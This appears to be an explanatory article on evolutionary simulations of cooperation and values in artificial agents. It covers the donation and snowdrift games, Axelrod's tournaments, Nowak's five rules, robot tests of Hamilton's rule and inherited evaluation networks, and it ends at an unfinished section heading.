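# Evolutionary simulations as a way to study values and alignment in artificial agents

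## What is an evolutionary simulation, and what would it mean for values to emerge in one?

An evolutionary simulation is a computer model of a population of agents. Each agent is a small program, or a list of numbers that determines how a program acts, and its copies inherit its traits. The model lets the agents act, copies some of them more often than others, changes a few of the copies at random, and repeats this for hundreds or even millions of generations. A researcher then looks at which traits have spread. When the traits concern how agents treat one another, such as whether they share, retaliate or cheat, researchers can use the model to study where these tendencies come from and whether anything that deserves to be called a value could arise among artificial agents without a programmer putting it there.

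The method grew out of game theory and artificial life. In the early 1970s John Maynard Smith and George Price took game theory, until then mostly a theory of rational players, and replaced reasoning with reproduction, so that strategies that earn more leave more offspring. Robert Axelrod soon applied the idea to cooperation between programs in his computer tournaments. Other researchers bred programs to study the programs themselves, in a field that Christopher Langton named "artificial life" in 1986. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, a program's success depended only on how fast it copied itself. The programs grew shorter, and some began to run their neighbours' copying code instead of carrying their own. In 1993 Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began Avida, where programs earn extra processor time by solving small computing tasks. Since 2024 researchers have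 also studied populations of agents built on language models.

### Three conditions and one loop

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and parents who leave many descendants tend to have offspring who do the same (heredity). The population will change while all three hold.

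Natural selection requires surprisingly little. Offspring can come to resemble their parents through culture as well as through genes. Resources can be plentiful. A population of two bacterial strains with more broth than they can use will still evolve if one strain divides faster. Even nonliving things can evolve. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copied bare RNA molecules. In the presence of a substance that hinders copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original doubled every 4.1 minutes.

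Programs can meet Lewontin's three conditions as easily as molecules can. *Evolution and Natural Selection* points out that his list works best as a conditional statement that if all three conditions hold, evolution follows. In a simulation, the programmer ensures that they hold, so the population is expected to change, and only the direction of the change could be a discovery.

Take a population of 100 agents, each carrying a single number between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it helps a partner when it has the chance. One generation then runs like this:

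1. **Act.** The program pairs the agents at random, and each one helps or does not, as its number dictates.
2. **Score.** The program adds up what each agent gained and lost.
3. **Select.** A rule turns the scores into chances of becoming a parent.
4. **Copy.** The parents' numbers pass to a new set of agents, which replaces the old one.
5. **Mutate.** In a few of the new agents the program nudges the number up or down.

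The selection criterion is what determines which agents get copied. Here it is the score; in other models it is a test result, a price or survival alone. An agent's fitness is the expected number of copies it leaves under these rules. Helpfulness affects an agent's fitness only through its effect on the score.

The loop is powerful because repeating it lets small gains accumulate. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, illustrates this with Richard Dawkins's example of searching for the 23-letter string METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Guessing all the letters afresh once a second would take about 10<sup>25</sup> years, but keeping the correct letters and guessing only the rest again takes about ten minutes. If mutation scrambles correct letters too often, gains are lost as fast as they are made and the search becomes random again. Arthur calls the point where this happens the error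 threshold. He also treats Lewontin's conditions as one special case of cumulative search, which can also occur in a single entity that changes over time but never reproduces.

### Who gets copied

Step three involves several choices by the modeller that are easy to miss. The crudest selection rule is truncation, which ranks the agents, copies the top ones and discards the rest. Arthur's version of the letter search is an extreme case, in which only the best of each batch of mutated strings becomes the parent of the next batch. Under truncation only rank matters, and an agent just below the cut-off leaves no copies.

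Fitness-proportional choice is gentler. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, compare it to a roulette wheel on which each agent's slice is proportional to its fitness, so an agent with fitness 3 is three times as likely to be chosen as an agent with fitness 1. This fails when payoffs are negative, because probabilities can't be. A common fix is to set fitness to exp(*wπ*), where *π* is the payoff and *w* is the intensity of selection. Machine learning uses the same formula under the name softmax. With this formula, only differences between payoffs affect the agents' relative chances. An agent whose payoff is one point higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen when *w* is 1, but only 1.01 times as likely when *w* is 0.01, which makes the choice almost random.

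Rules also differ in how many agents they replace at a time. The Wright–Fisher process replaces the whole generation at once. The Moran process replaces one agent at a time. The program picks a parent with probability proportional to fitness, copies it, and deletes an agent picked at random, so the population size stays constant.

In a third family of rules, agents imitate one another and none die. An agent compares its payoff with that of another agent, chosen at random, and adopts the other's strategy with a probability that depends on the difference. In a standard version with *w* at 1, an agent switches to a strategy that earns one point more with probability 0.73, and to one that earns one point less with probability 0.27. These rules apply equally well to people who copy a successful neighbour and to software agents that copy one another's instructions.

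### The donation game

Much work on cooperation starts from the donation game, in which each of two agents can give up some points so that the other gains a larger number. Suppose cooperating means giving up 1 point so that the other agent gains 3, and defecting means giving up nothing. Two cooperators end up with 2 points each, and two defectors with none. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 point and the defector gains 3. An agent is one point better off defecting whatever its partner does, so the game is a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma.

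For a very large population, mathematicians describe selection with the replicator equation:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(\pi_i - \bar{\pi})$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of type *i* in the population, $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which that share changes, $\pi_i$ is the type's fitness (in this game, its average payoff), and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average fitness of the whole population. A type's share grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below.

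Hauert, in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, works the equation through for a well-mixed population, one in which every agent is equally likely to meet every other. With the numbers above it goes as follows. Let *x* be the share of cooperators. Any agent, of either type, meets a cooperator with probability *x* and then receives 3. Defectors therefore earn 3*x* on average. Cooperators earn 3*x* − 1, because they always pay. The population average is 2*x*. Cooperators thus differ from the average by 3*x* − 1 − 2*x*, which is −(1 − *x*), and the equation becomes

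$$\dot{x} = -x(1-x)$$

This is negative for every mixture of the two types, so cooperation dies out. If cooperators start at 99% of the population, their share falls to 50% after 4.6 units of time and to 1% after another 4.6. Over the same period, the average payoff falls from 1.98 to 0.02, even though selection follows the rule at every moment.

In general the rate is −*cx*(1 − *x*), where *c* is the cost, so it does not depend on the benefit. Raising the benefit from 3 to 300 would not slow the decline, because in a well-mixed population both types are equally likely to receive the cooperators' gifts. For cooperation to survive in this game, something must direct more of the gifts to cooperators. One candidate is assortment, the degree to which agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance.

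The modeller can also choose a different game. Hauert's alternative is the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck on either side of a drift. Both get home if anyone shovels, and they split the work if both do. If getting home is still worth 3 and the work still takes away 1, the same equation leads to a stable population with 80% cooperators. They earn 2.4 each, slightly less than the 2.5 they would earn if everyone shovelled. The agents in the two models have the same two traits to choose from and only the payoffs differ, so when a simulation seems to have produced nice or nasty agents, the reason may be the payoffs the modeller chose.

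The replicator equation can describe imitation as well as birth and death. As *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) notes, it describes imitation in the limit of an infinitely large population. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert started from how individual agents copy one another and found that some copying rules lead to the standard equation and others to an adjusted version.

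### Chance, and the neutral control

Simulated populations are finite, so a strategy can die out by chance. Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014) give an example in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*, with rock, paper and scissors as the three heritable strategies. For the payoffs they chose, the replicator equation yields an endless cycle in which each type nearly takes over and then gives way to the next. In a simulation with 1,024 agents, the cycle soon stopped because two types went extinct. One type always survives, but which one depends on chance. The takeover of a whole population by one type is called fixation, and without mutation it is permanent.

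How often would a trait reach fixation by luck alone? Take *N* agents of equal fitness, one of which carries a mutation that makes no difference to anything. Under the Moran process the whole population will in time descend from a single one of today's agents. Since all are equally fit, each has the same chance of being that ancestor, and the mutant's chance is 1/*N*. Traulsen and Hauert get the same answer from a formula that also covers unequal fitness:

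$$\frac{1}{\phi_1} = 1 + \gamma_1 + \gamma_1\gamma_2 + \dots + \gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_{N-1}$$

Here $\phi_1$ is the probability that one mutant takes over, and $\gamma_j$ is the chance that the number of mutants drops from *j* to *j* − 1, divided by the chance that it rises to *j* + 1. For a neutral mutant every $\gamma_j$ is 1, so the right-hand side is a sum of *N* ones, which makes $\phi_1$ equal to 1/*N*.

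The same formula applies to the donation game. Let 100 agents all play one another, with exponential fitness and *w* at 0.01. A lone cooperator among 99 defectors then takes over with a probability of about 0.57%, or once in about 175 attempts. This is below the neutral 1% because selection works against the cooperator. (With *w* at 0.1, the probability falls to about four in a million.) A researcher who sees cooperation take over a population once has therefore learned little about whether selection favours it. It is more useful to compare the fixation probability with 1/*N*. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* builds this comparison into its measure by multiplying each strategy's fixation probability by *N*, so that a neutral strategy scores 1.

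Mutation bias, like luck, can change a population's traits without selection. It pushes them in one direction because copying errors produce some traits more often than others. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, showed that unequal mutation rates can reverse any disadvantage in a game between two strategies, as long as selection is not infinitely strong. In the example with *w* at 0.01, a lone defector is about 2.8 times as likely to take over as a lone cooperator. If mutations are rare but turn defectors into cooperators three times as often as the reverse, the population will spend more than half its time cooperating, even though selection opposes cooperation throughout.

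The set of available strategies can do the same. A popular set for repeated games contains always cooperate, always defect, and tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Always cooperate and tit for tat both cooperate fully with copies of themselves, so a population that drifted among the three strategies without selection would cooperate two thirds of the time.

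A careful study needs a neutral control, a run that keeps copying and mutation but removes selection. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) built one, which they called a neutral shadow, for Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate. Whenever an agent was born in Echo, one was also born in the shadow population, but to a parent chosen at random. Deaths and the mutation rate matched as well. Comparing the two runs let them estimate how much of the persistence in Echo came from adaptation. Earlier studies of another model, Ecolab, had used a threshold of 10 individuals for counting a species as an adaptive success. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* raised the threshold to 50 because the real run and its shadow looked nearly the same between 10 and 50.

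Adami and colleagues say simulations are useful because the formulas for evolution assume a fixed list of strategies, or at most one new mutant at a time. A typical simulation has about 1,000 agents and roughly one mutation per genome, so many improved variants compete at once while new ones keep arriving, and the standard mathematics of fixation does not apply. Adami and colleagues still regard mathematics as crucial for validating the simulations.

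### Behaviour, disposition, value

In the mathematical models, as Hauert notes, cooperation means acts that benefit others at a cost to the actor, and motives are not part of the definition. This definition works well for studying the donation game, but what the models measure differs from what people mean when they ask whether values could emerge.

A behaviour is an act, such as one agent giving up 1 unit of payoff to give another 3. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, and a cooperative disposition is a heritable tendency to give up payoff to benefit another agent. Tit for tat is an example. García and Traulsen store it in three bits, which fix the opening move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection. The agent consists only of these bits, so it has no rule for choosing a move in a different game, such as one with three possible moves.

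A value is an internal standard that guides an agent's choices across many situations. It can take the form of a reward function, a preference or a written principle. About the simplest case is an agent that carries one number, the weight it gives to its partner's gain, and chooses whatever makes its own payoff plus the weighted gain of the partner as large as possible. With a weight of 0.5 it gives in the donation game, since half of 3 is more than the cost of 1. Cut the benefit to 1.5 and it stops giving. Anyone who had watched only the original game could not have told this agent from one that always gives, and a longer record of the same game would not have helped. Only a change of situation separates them. (None of this implies that the agent feels anything. "Value" here is a claim about what steers the choices.)

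A reasonable minimum for saying that a value has emerged is that the starting population lacked it, it spread further than it does in the neutral control, and it guides choices in situations that never counted toward the score. Even when these conditions are met, emergence is a matter of degree. If the modeller gave every agent a slot for "weight on the partner's gain", selection has set the strength of a value whose form a human wrote. The result would be stronger if agents without any such slot came to act by a standard of that kind. Experiments with evolved reward functions are the most direct attempts to get from dispositions to values.

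### Three meanings of "alignment"

Writers in this field use "alignment" in three senses, and the donation game shows how they differ. Some mean cooperation among the agents, which makes the cooperators the aligned ones. Others mean a good score on the selection criterion. In that sense the defectors are aligned, because they outscore the cooperators in every mixed population. In AI safety, the word usually means a disposition to serve human interests. The donation game can't test for this because it has no human for an agent to help or harm.

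Even when humans are involved, agents can cooperate with one another and score well without being aligned with humans. For example, shop owners' pricing programs might all hold out for a high price. The programs cooperate with one another and score well if profit is the criterion, but customers pay more. In another case, people might grade the agents on a test and copy the best. The test is then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want, and a high score is evidence of alignment with humans only to the extent that the test tracks that quality. A headline result such as "aligned agents evolved" should therefore specify whom or what the agents are aligned with.

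How much a result has to prove depends on its purpose. For researchers who want to explain how a disposition could arise at all, a toy model can be enough, since it can show that a route exists or, like the donation game in a well-mixed population, that none does. Predicting what will become of populations of AI systems, as companies copy some and drop others, is harder because the model's selection criterion, mutations and pattern of encounters have to resemble the real ones. Changing even one line of the payoffs, as in the step from the donation game to the snowdrift game, can change the outcome. Other researchers hope to build AI by breeding agents with dispositions that a designer has chosen. Their simulated world does not have to resemble anything in nature, but the dispositions have to last once the agents leave it.

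## Under what conditions do cooperative dispositions evolve?

Cooperation dies out in the well-mixed donation game because cooperators and defectors receive the same help, but only cooperators give up payoff to provide it. For cooperation to spread instead, cooperators must receive more help than defectors, by enough to outweigh what they lose by giving.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Cooperation can evolve when agents meet repeatedly, because an agent can then make its help depend on what its partner did before. In 1979 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to write programs for a repeated version of it. On each move, both programs got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got none. Each of the 14 entries played 200 moves against every other entry, against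 a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. The entry with the most points won.

Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest of the 14 programs, and it won. It averaged 504 points per match, while two programs that always cooperate get 600 each when they play each other. Axelrod published an analysis and invited entries for a second tournament, in which the players would not know how long a match would last. He received 62 entries from six countries, most of them from computer hobbyists, and tit for tat won again.

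Tit for tat can't outscore its partner in any single match, since it only defects in reply to a defection. It won Axelrod's first tournament by doing fairly well in most of its matches. The top eight entries were all "nice", his word for never defecting first, and they got about 600 points each whenever they met one another.

Tit for tat's victory owed a lot to the format and the programs it faced, so it doesn't show that tit for tat is a good strategy in general, as many readers concluded. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, took the match scores from the first tournament and changed only the format. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit for tat.) They split the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent the winner of each group to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible splits. Tit for tat won 11% of the time, and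 a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%. The eight nice programs together still won 99.7% of the time, so the success of nice programs depended much less on the format than tit for tat's did.

The original Fortran programs from the second tournament survive. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got them running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, because some of the programs make random choices. Tit for tat won 63% of the repeats, and Otto Borufsen's entry, which originally came third, won 31%. Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat, but it has ways to break out of cycles of retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether its opponent looks random or mostly hostile. When Knight and colleagues added newer strategies, they found that the original field had especially favoured tit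 for tat, and that several lesser-known entries did well in more varied fields and when moves sometimes went wrong. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a field of 176 strategies in which tit for tat did not win once in 50,000 repetitions.

Errors hurt tit for tat. If two copies of it play the donation game repeatedly and one accidentally fails to help, the other retaliates on the next move. The first then retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each averages 1 point per move instead of 2 until another error changes the pattern.

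*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) discusses two alternatives to tit for tat. Generous tit for tat helps a partner who has just defected with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, where *b* is the benefit of a gift and *c* is its cost, so the probability is two thirds when *b* is 3 and *c* is 1. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move went well and changes it otherwise. If one of two such players defects by accident, it does well and defects again, while its partner does badly and switches to defecting. Both then do badly, so both return to cooperating. According to Nowak, tit for tat is good at starting cooperation among defectors, and win-stay, lose-shift is better at maintaining it.

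### Letting the strategies evolve

A tournament ranks strategies that people wrote, but those strategies don't reproduce. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) evolved strategies with a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds strings of symbols through selection, mutation and the mixing of two parents' strings. His strategies could take the last three rounds into account. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and each strategy had 64 genes, each C (cooperate) or D (defect), that set its reply to each history. Six more genes supplied an imaginary history for the start of the match. Seventy genes allow about 10<sup>21</sup> strings, far too many to try one by one.

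Axelrod started each run with 20 random strings and scored them in matches of 151 moves against eight programs from the second tournament. Eight were enough because a program's results against them explained 98% of the variance in full tournament scores. Strings with an average score got one mating, those a standard deviation above average got two, and those a standard deviation below got none. After 50 generations, the median string typically did about as well as tit for tat, and the evolved strategies made the same choice as tit for tat 95% of the time.

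In 11 of the 40 runs, however, the median strategy did clearly better than tit for tat, scoring at least 450 points against 428. The strategies in these runs weren't nice, although niceness had looked like the main lesson of the tournaments. They defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, and used the reply to find out what sort of opponent they had. They then exploited one of the eight programs and returned to cooperating with most of the others. Axelrod doubted that these strategies would do well elsewhere, because if the program they exploited could become rarer, exploiting it would remove the source of their advantage.

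He then let the 20 strategies play one another, so that the environment changed along with the population. In a typical run, cooperation fell at first, because most random strategies don't respond to what their partner does, and defecting is the best response to an unresponsive partner. After ten or twenty generations cooperation began to rise, because some strategies had begun to reciprocate, and these did very well with one another without losing much to plain defectors.

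Repeated runs also helped Axelrod separate selection from luck. Some genes became uniform within a population but took different values in different runs. These genes hardly affected the score, and every member of the population had inherited them from the same few successful ancestors.

### Nowak's five rules

Axelrod's simulations show that cooperation can evolve when agents meet repeatedly, but they don't show how much repetition is needed. Nowak gives a condition for cooperation to evolve through repeated interaction, and one for each of four other mechanisms.

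| Mechanism | What matters | Condition | With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | *r*, the relatedness of giver and receiver | *r* > *c*/*b* | Siblings (1/2) qualify, cousins (1/8) don't |
| Direct reciprocity | *w*, the chance of another round with the same partner | *w* > *c*/*b* | More than 1.5 rounds on average |
| Indirect reciprocity | *q*, the chance of knowing a partner's reputation | *q* > *c*/*b* | Better than a one-in-three chance |
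| Network reciprocity | *k*, the average number of neighbours | *b*/*c* > *k* | Fewer than 3 neighbours |
| Group selection | *n*, the maximum group size, and *m*, the number of groups | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | *n* less than twice *m* |

The condition for kin selection is Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Relatedness is the probability that two agents share a gene by descent. Suppose the agents in the donation game play only with siblings, so that *r* is 1/2. Half the time, an agent's partner has inherited the same trait. The other half, the partner is in effect a random member of the population, in which a share *x* cooperates. A cooperator then receives help with probability 1/2 + *x*/2, and a defector with probability *x*/2. Cooperators earn 0.5 + 1.5*x* after paying their cost, and defectors earn 1.5*x*. The cooperators are half a point ahead in every mixture, and the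 replicator equation becomes

$$\dot{x} = 0.5\,x(1-x)$$

If cooperators start at 1% of the population, their share reaches 50% after 9.2 units of time and 99% after another 9.2. Among cousins, cooperators score 0.625 points less than non-cooperators by the same calculation, so they die out.

As an example of direct reciprocity, suppose tit-for-tat players compete with agents that always defect, and each round leads to another with probability 0.75. A match then lasts 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 2 points a round, or 8 in an average match. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gains 3 points in the first round, while its partner loses 1, and neither gets anything afterwards. Two defectors get nothing. A lone defector therefore can't spread in a population of tit-for-tat players, because it earns 3 points a match while they earn 8 with each other.

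A population of defectors is also stable, because a rare tit-for-tat player loses 1 point per match there and the defectors lose nothing. If tit for tat makes up a share *x* of the population, it earns 9*x* − 1 on average and the defectors earn 3*x*, so it grows only if its share exceeds one sixth. This threshold is higher with fewer repetitions. At *w* = 0.4, the condition *w* > *c*/*b* still holds, but tit for tat has to start with more than three quarters of the population. In a small population, tit for tat can pass the threshold by chance. Nowak showed that, under weak selection, a single tit-for-tat player is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if *b*/*c* > (3 − 2*w*)/*w*. At *w* = 0.75 the right-hand side is 2, so a ratio of 3 is enough.

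Among siblings, cooperators do better than defectors even when cooperators are rare. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, draw a related distinction between the five mechanisms that support cooperation. Direct and indirect reciprocity reduce only the temptation to exploit a cooperator, whereas kin selection, networks and groups also reduce the risk of cooperating with a defector.

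Indirect reciprocity works between agents that may never meet again. Agents observe how others behave and share what they see, and cooperators help anyone not known as a defector. This requires a norm that determines which actions earn a good reputation. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) models how this norm evolves under selection both within and between groups. Under the norm that emerged, an agent gains a good reputation by helping someone with a good reputation or refusing to help someone with a bad one, and gains a bad reputation by refusing to help the former or helping the latter.

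On a network, cooperators can form clusters in which they mostly help one another. In Nowak's model of group selection, defectors reproduce faster than cooperators inside any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split in two more often, and each split eliminates another group. With 20 groups of at most 10 members, selection favors cooperation if the benefit of a cooperative act is more than 1.5 times its cost. This threshold assumes weak selection and rare splits.

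### Testing Hamilton's rule with simulated robots

Hamilton's rule is hard to test quantitatively in animals, because biologists can rarely measure how much an altruistic act lowers an animal's fitness or raises the recipient's. In a simulation, the researcher sets both. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated small wheeled robots that searched an arena in groups of eight and pushed food items to a white wall. A neural network controlled each robot, and 33 genes set the strengths of its 33 connections. Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept or shared the reward for an item it had delivered. A robot that kept the reward got *c* points. If it shared, it got nothing and the other seven robots in its group split *b* points equally.

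The experimenters set relatedness by cloning. Groups of eight identical robots had a relatedness of 1, and groups of eight robots from different parents, assigned at random, had a relatedness of 0. For values in between, the experimenters mixed clones in fixed proportions. For example, in a group with three copies of one robot, three of a second and two of a third, a robot's groupmate is its clone about a quarter of the time. Five levels of relatedness and five ratios of cost to benefit made 25 treatments. In each treatment, 20 separate populations of 200 groups evolved for 500 generations. Robots reproduced in proportion to the points they collected, including their shares of what others gave away.

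The robots started with random genes and shared about half their items. By the end, sharing was common wherever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and rare wherever it was smaller. Unrelated robots shared almost nothing, even when a shared item was worth 100 times as much to the rest of the group as to the finder.

Where *r* equalled *c*/*b*, sharing neither helped nor hindered the spread of a robot's genes, so these treatments served as a neutral control. The average level of sharing stayed near one half, as expected without selection, but individual populations drifted far apart. The standardised variance between them was 0.204, compared with 0.018 where selection favoured sharing and 0.015 where it opposed it. Drift alone therefore can't explain the consistent results on either side of the threshold.

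Hamilton's rule is usually derived by assuming that genes have small effects and don't interact, but it held for the robots even though they violated both assumptions. In tests on the final generation of two treatments, over 40% of single mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and the effect of a mutation depended on the robot's other genes in nearly 60% of cases. The experiment was designed to satisfy a third assumption, that a shared item is worth the same however many others also share. Waibel and colleagues point out that in nature the benefits of helping often depend on what others do. The experiment also gave every robot a ready-made output for sharing, so sharing evolved through changes in how robots used that output.

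*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes a similar contrast with pairs of robots that could not reciprocate because they had no memory. The robots evolved to help when they were paired with clones. With random partners, they became efficient foragers that helped less often than they would have by accident, which means they had evolved to avoid helping.

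### Favouring one's own group

The robots could not tell a clone from a stranger, and they helped because the experimenters had put clones around them. In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod (2006) gave their agents a visible mark by which to tell neighbours apart. The agents live on a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrap around. Each inherits one of four colours, a rule for whether to help neighbours of its own colour, and a rule for whether to help neighbours of other colours. This allows four strategies: help everyone, help only one's own colour, help only other colours, or help no one. Colour does not itself affect fitness, and any colour can go with any strategy.

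At the start of each period, a newcomer with random traits arrives at an empty site. Each agent starts the period with a 12% chance of reproducing, then plays one round of the donation game with each of its neighbours, up to four in all. Giving help lowers the giver's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the receiver's by 3. Each agent with an empty site next to it then reproduces with the resulting probability, and the offspring settles there. Each of the offspring's traits has a 0.5% chance of mutating. At the end of the period, every agent has a 10% chance of dying. The agents have no memory, so they cannot repay help or punish a refusal.

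After 2,000 periods, about three quarters of the agents helped only their own colour, compared with one quarter if the four strategies had been equally common. Offspring settle next to their parents, so a patch of one colour is largely a family. Colour is therefore a rough sign of kinship, and help within the patch goes mostly to relatives. Where two patches meet, an agent that helps everyone also loses something by helping strangers, who may give nothing back. An agent that helps only its own colour avoids that loss.

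The colours probably explain less of the cooperation than the headline result suggests. Jansson (2013), in *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism*, argues that because an agent's neighbours in this model are mostly its clones, the model does little to explain favouritism towards strangers who merely share a label. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* reports a more direct test, in which more cooperation evolved when the groups were removed from the model. Local reproduction seems to make helping advantageous here, while the colours mainly limit who gets the help.

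### Who receives the help

It may look like a coincidence that *r*, *w* and *q* all have to exceed the same ratio, *c*/*b*. They do because each measures how much likelier a cooperator is than a defector to receive help. Among siblings the difference was 1/2, which is *r*. For the other two, take a population in which nearly everyone cooperates. Under direct reciprocity a cooperator gets help in every round and a defector only in the first, which is a fraction 1 − *w* of an average match, so the difference is *w*. Under indirect reciprocity a defector gets help only from agents who don't know its reputation, a fraction 1 − *q*, so the difference is *q*. In all three cases cooperation does better when

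$$b \times (\text{cooperator's chance of receiving help} - \text{defector's chance}) > c$$

In the well-mixed game, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, so cooperation does not evolve, however large its benefit. In networks and groups, cooperators tend to have other cooperators around them, so they are more likely than defectors to meet one.

Agents may also be able to help an outsider, someone who is not part of the population and leaves no copies in it. Humans would be outsiders to a population of software agents that copied one another without human control. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point so that the outsider gains 300. The outsider carries no copy of the agent's traits, so relatedness is zero. If the outsider can't return the favour and no other agent rewards it, agents who help end up 1 point behind those who don't. Their share shrinks at the rate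 *x*(1 − *x*), just as the cooperators' share did in the well-mixed donation game. The 300 points don't appear in the equation because they add nothing to any agent's fitness. This is true even if the agents cooperate perfectly with one another.

Helping an outsider is more likely to evolve if the outsider can repay it. If the outsider gives 3 points for every point of help and stops when an agent refuses, the agents are back in the game of direct reciprocity, and helping can be stable when *w* exceeds 1/3. The outsider must be able to stop, because agents have no reason to help one that gives unconditionally. For example, an agent playing win-stay, lose-shift that once fails to help such a giver gets a high payoff, so it keeps failing to help until an error interrupts it.

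Reputation could protect an outsider who has nothing to offer if agents regarded the outsider as good and thought badly of anyone who refused to help. But this norm would also have to survive selection. In a model where groups compete, a group that gives points to outsiders has fewer left for its own members and should grow more slowly than a group that doesn't.

An outsider might also benefit from agents that can't tell it from their own kind. A trait such as "help whoever is next to you" can spread because neighbours are usually relatives, and agents with this trait would also help an outsider next to them. That help lasts until a mutation produces an agent that can tell the difference, since this agent avoids the fitness loss from helping the outsider and gives up no benefit by doing so.

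## Can selection produce values as well as fixed behaviours?

Selection can spread useful rules for acting, but an agent that keeps the same rule for life cannot adapt when its situation changes. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) evolved simple controllers for a simulated body that searches a dish for food. Each controller has twenty parameters and steers the body until an internal clock runs out, which takes twenty times longer near food. A mutated copy of a surviving controller then takes over. In three runs, the controllers evolved to use a signal for the food's direction and kept the body near food 68%, 74% and 86% of the time. Shkolnikov then swapped left and right in that signal. With mutation turned off, the controllers steered away from the food and kept the body near it less than 1% of the time. Populations recovered if mutation continued, but only because new controllers replaced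 the old ones. No single controller could correct itself, because none had a standard for judging results as good or bad.

Agents can inherit a standard for rating their own situation instead of fixed behaviours. In a two-level design, the genes set this standard, for example that being near food is good, and during its life the agent learns, or works out, which actions lead to high ratings. The number of copies it leaves still depends only on the modeller's selection criterion, so selection affects the standard only through the behaviour it produces. Such an agent could cope with a swapped signal within its lifetime, since turning the wrong way would lower its rating. *Learning and evolution* points out that an agent's senses constantly supply information that reveals only very indirectly how well it is doing, and that evolution may be able to turn this information into a teaching signal.

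### Ackley and Littman's inherited goals

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn if natural selection were their only feedback. Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, walls, and trees to hide in. The program gives them no task or reward. Agents die if they run out of energy or health, and reproduce if they have enough energy.

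Each agent has two small neural networks. The action network turns what the agent senses into a move. The agent inherits this network's starting weights, and learning then changes them. The evaluation network uses the same information to rate how good the situation is, as a single number. The agent inherits these weights too, but they stay fixed for life. After each move, the agent compares its new rating with the previous one. Learning makes the move more likely in similar situations if the rating rose and less likely if it fell.

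The evaluation network is a value in the sense used here. Ackley and Littman supplied the network but not its contents. An agent born with a network that rates carnivores highly would learn to approach them and probably die young. Populations with both learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of the two.

The original work reported few of its settings and no statistical tests, so it is hard to tell how much the inherited goals contributed. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world from the original description and published their code. They ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent, each ending when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps.

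| Kind of agent | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed networks, no learning or evolution | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Combining learning and evolution again worked best, but inheritance added only 61 steps to what learning achieved without it. Evolution without learning did worse than walking at random. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo got a larger gain by replacing the networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, which helped populations with both learning and evolution last another 202 steps. However, the trials were limited to 2,000 steps, which allows few generations of selection, so they are a weak test of what inherited goals can become over a long run.

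Ackley and Littman followed one well-adapted population far past their original time limit, and its inherited goals decayed. Early on, newborn agents had to learn to approach plants, and they could do so only if their evaluation networks rated plants as good. Selection therefore removed mutations that spoiled this rating. Later, agents were born with action networks that already steered them towards plants. Biologists call this shift from learned to innate behaviour the Baldwin effect. The later agents ate whether or not they rated plants highly, so mutations in the genes for that rating did little harm and accumulated. The population eventually died out.

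An inherited value can therefore decay without the agents' behaviour getting worse. Someone observing only their behaviour would not notice the decay until circumstances changed and the agents had to learn again, guided by the decayed value.

### Why the best reward may differ from fitness

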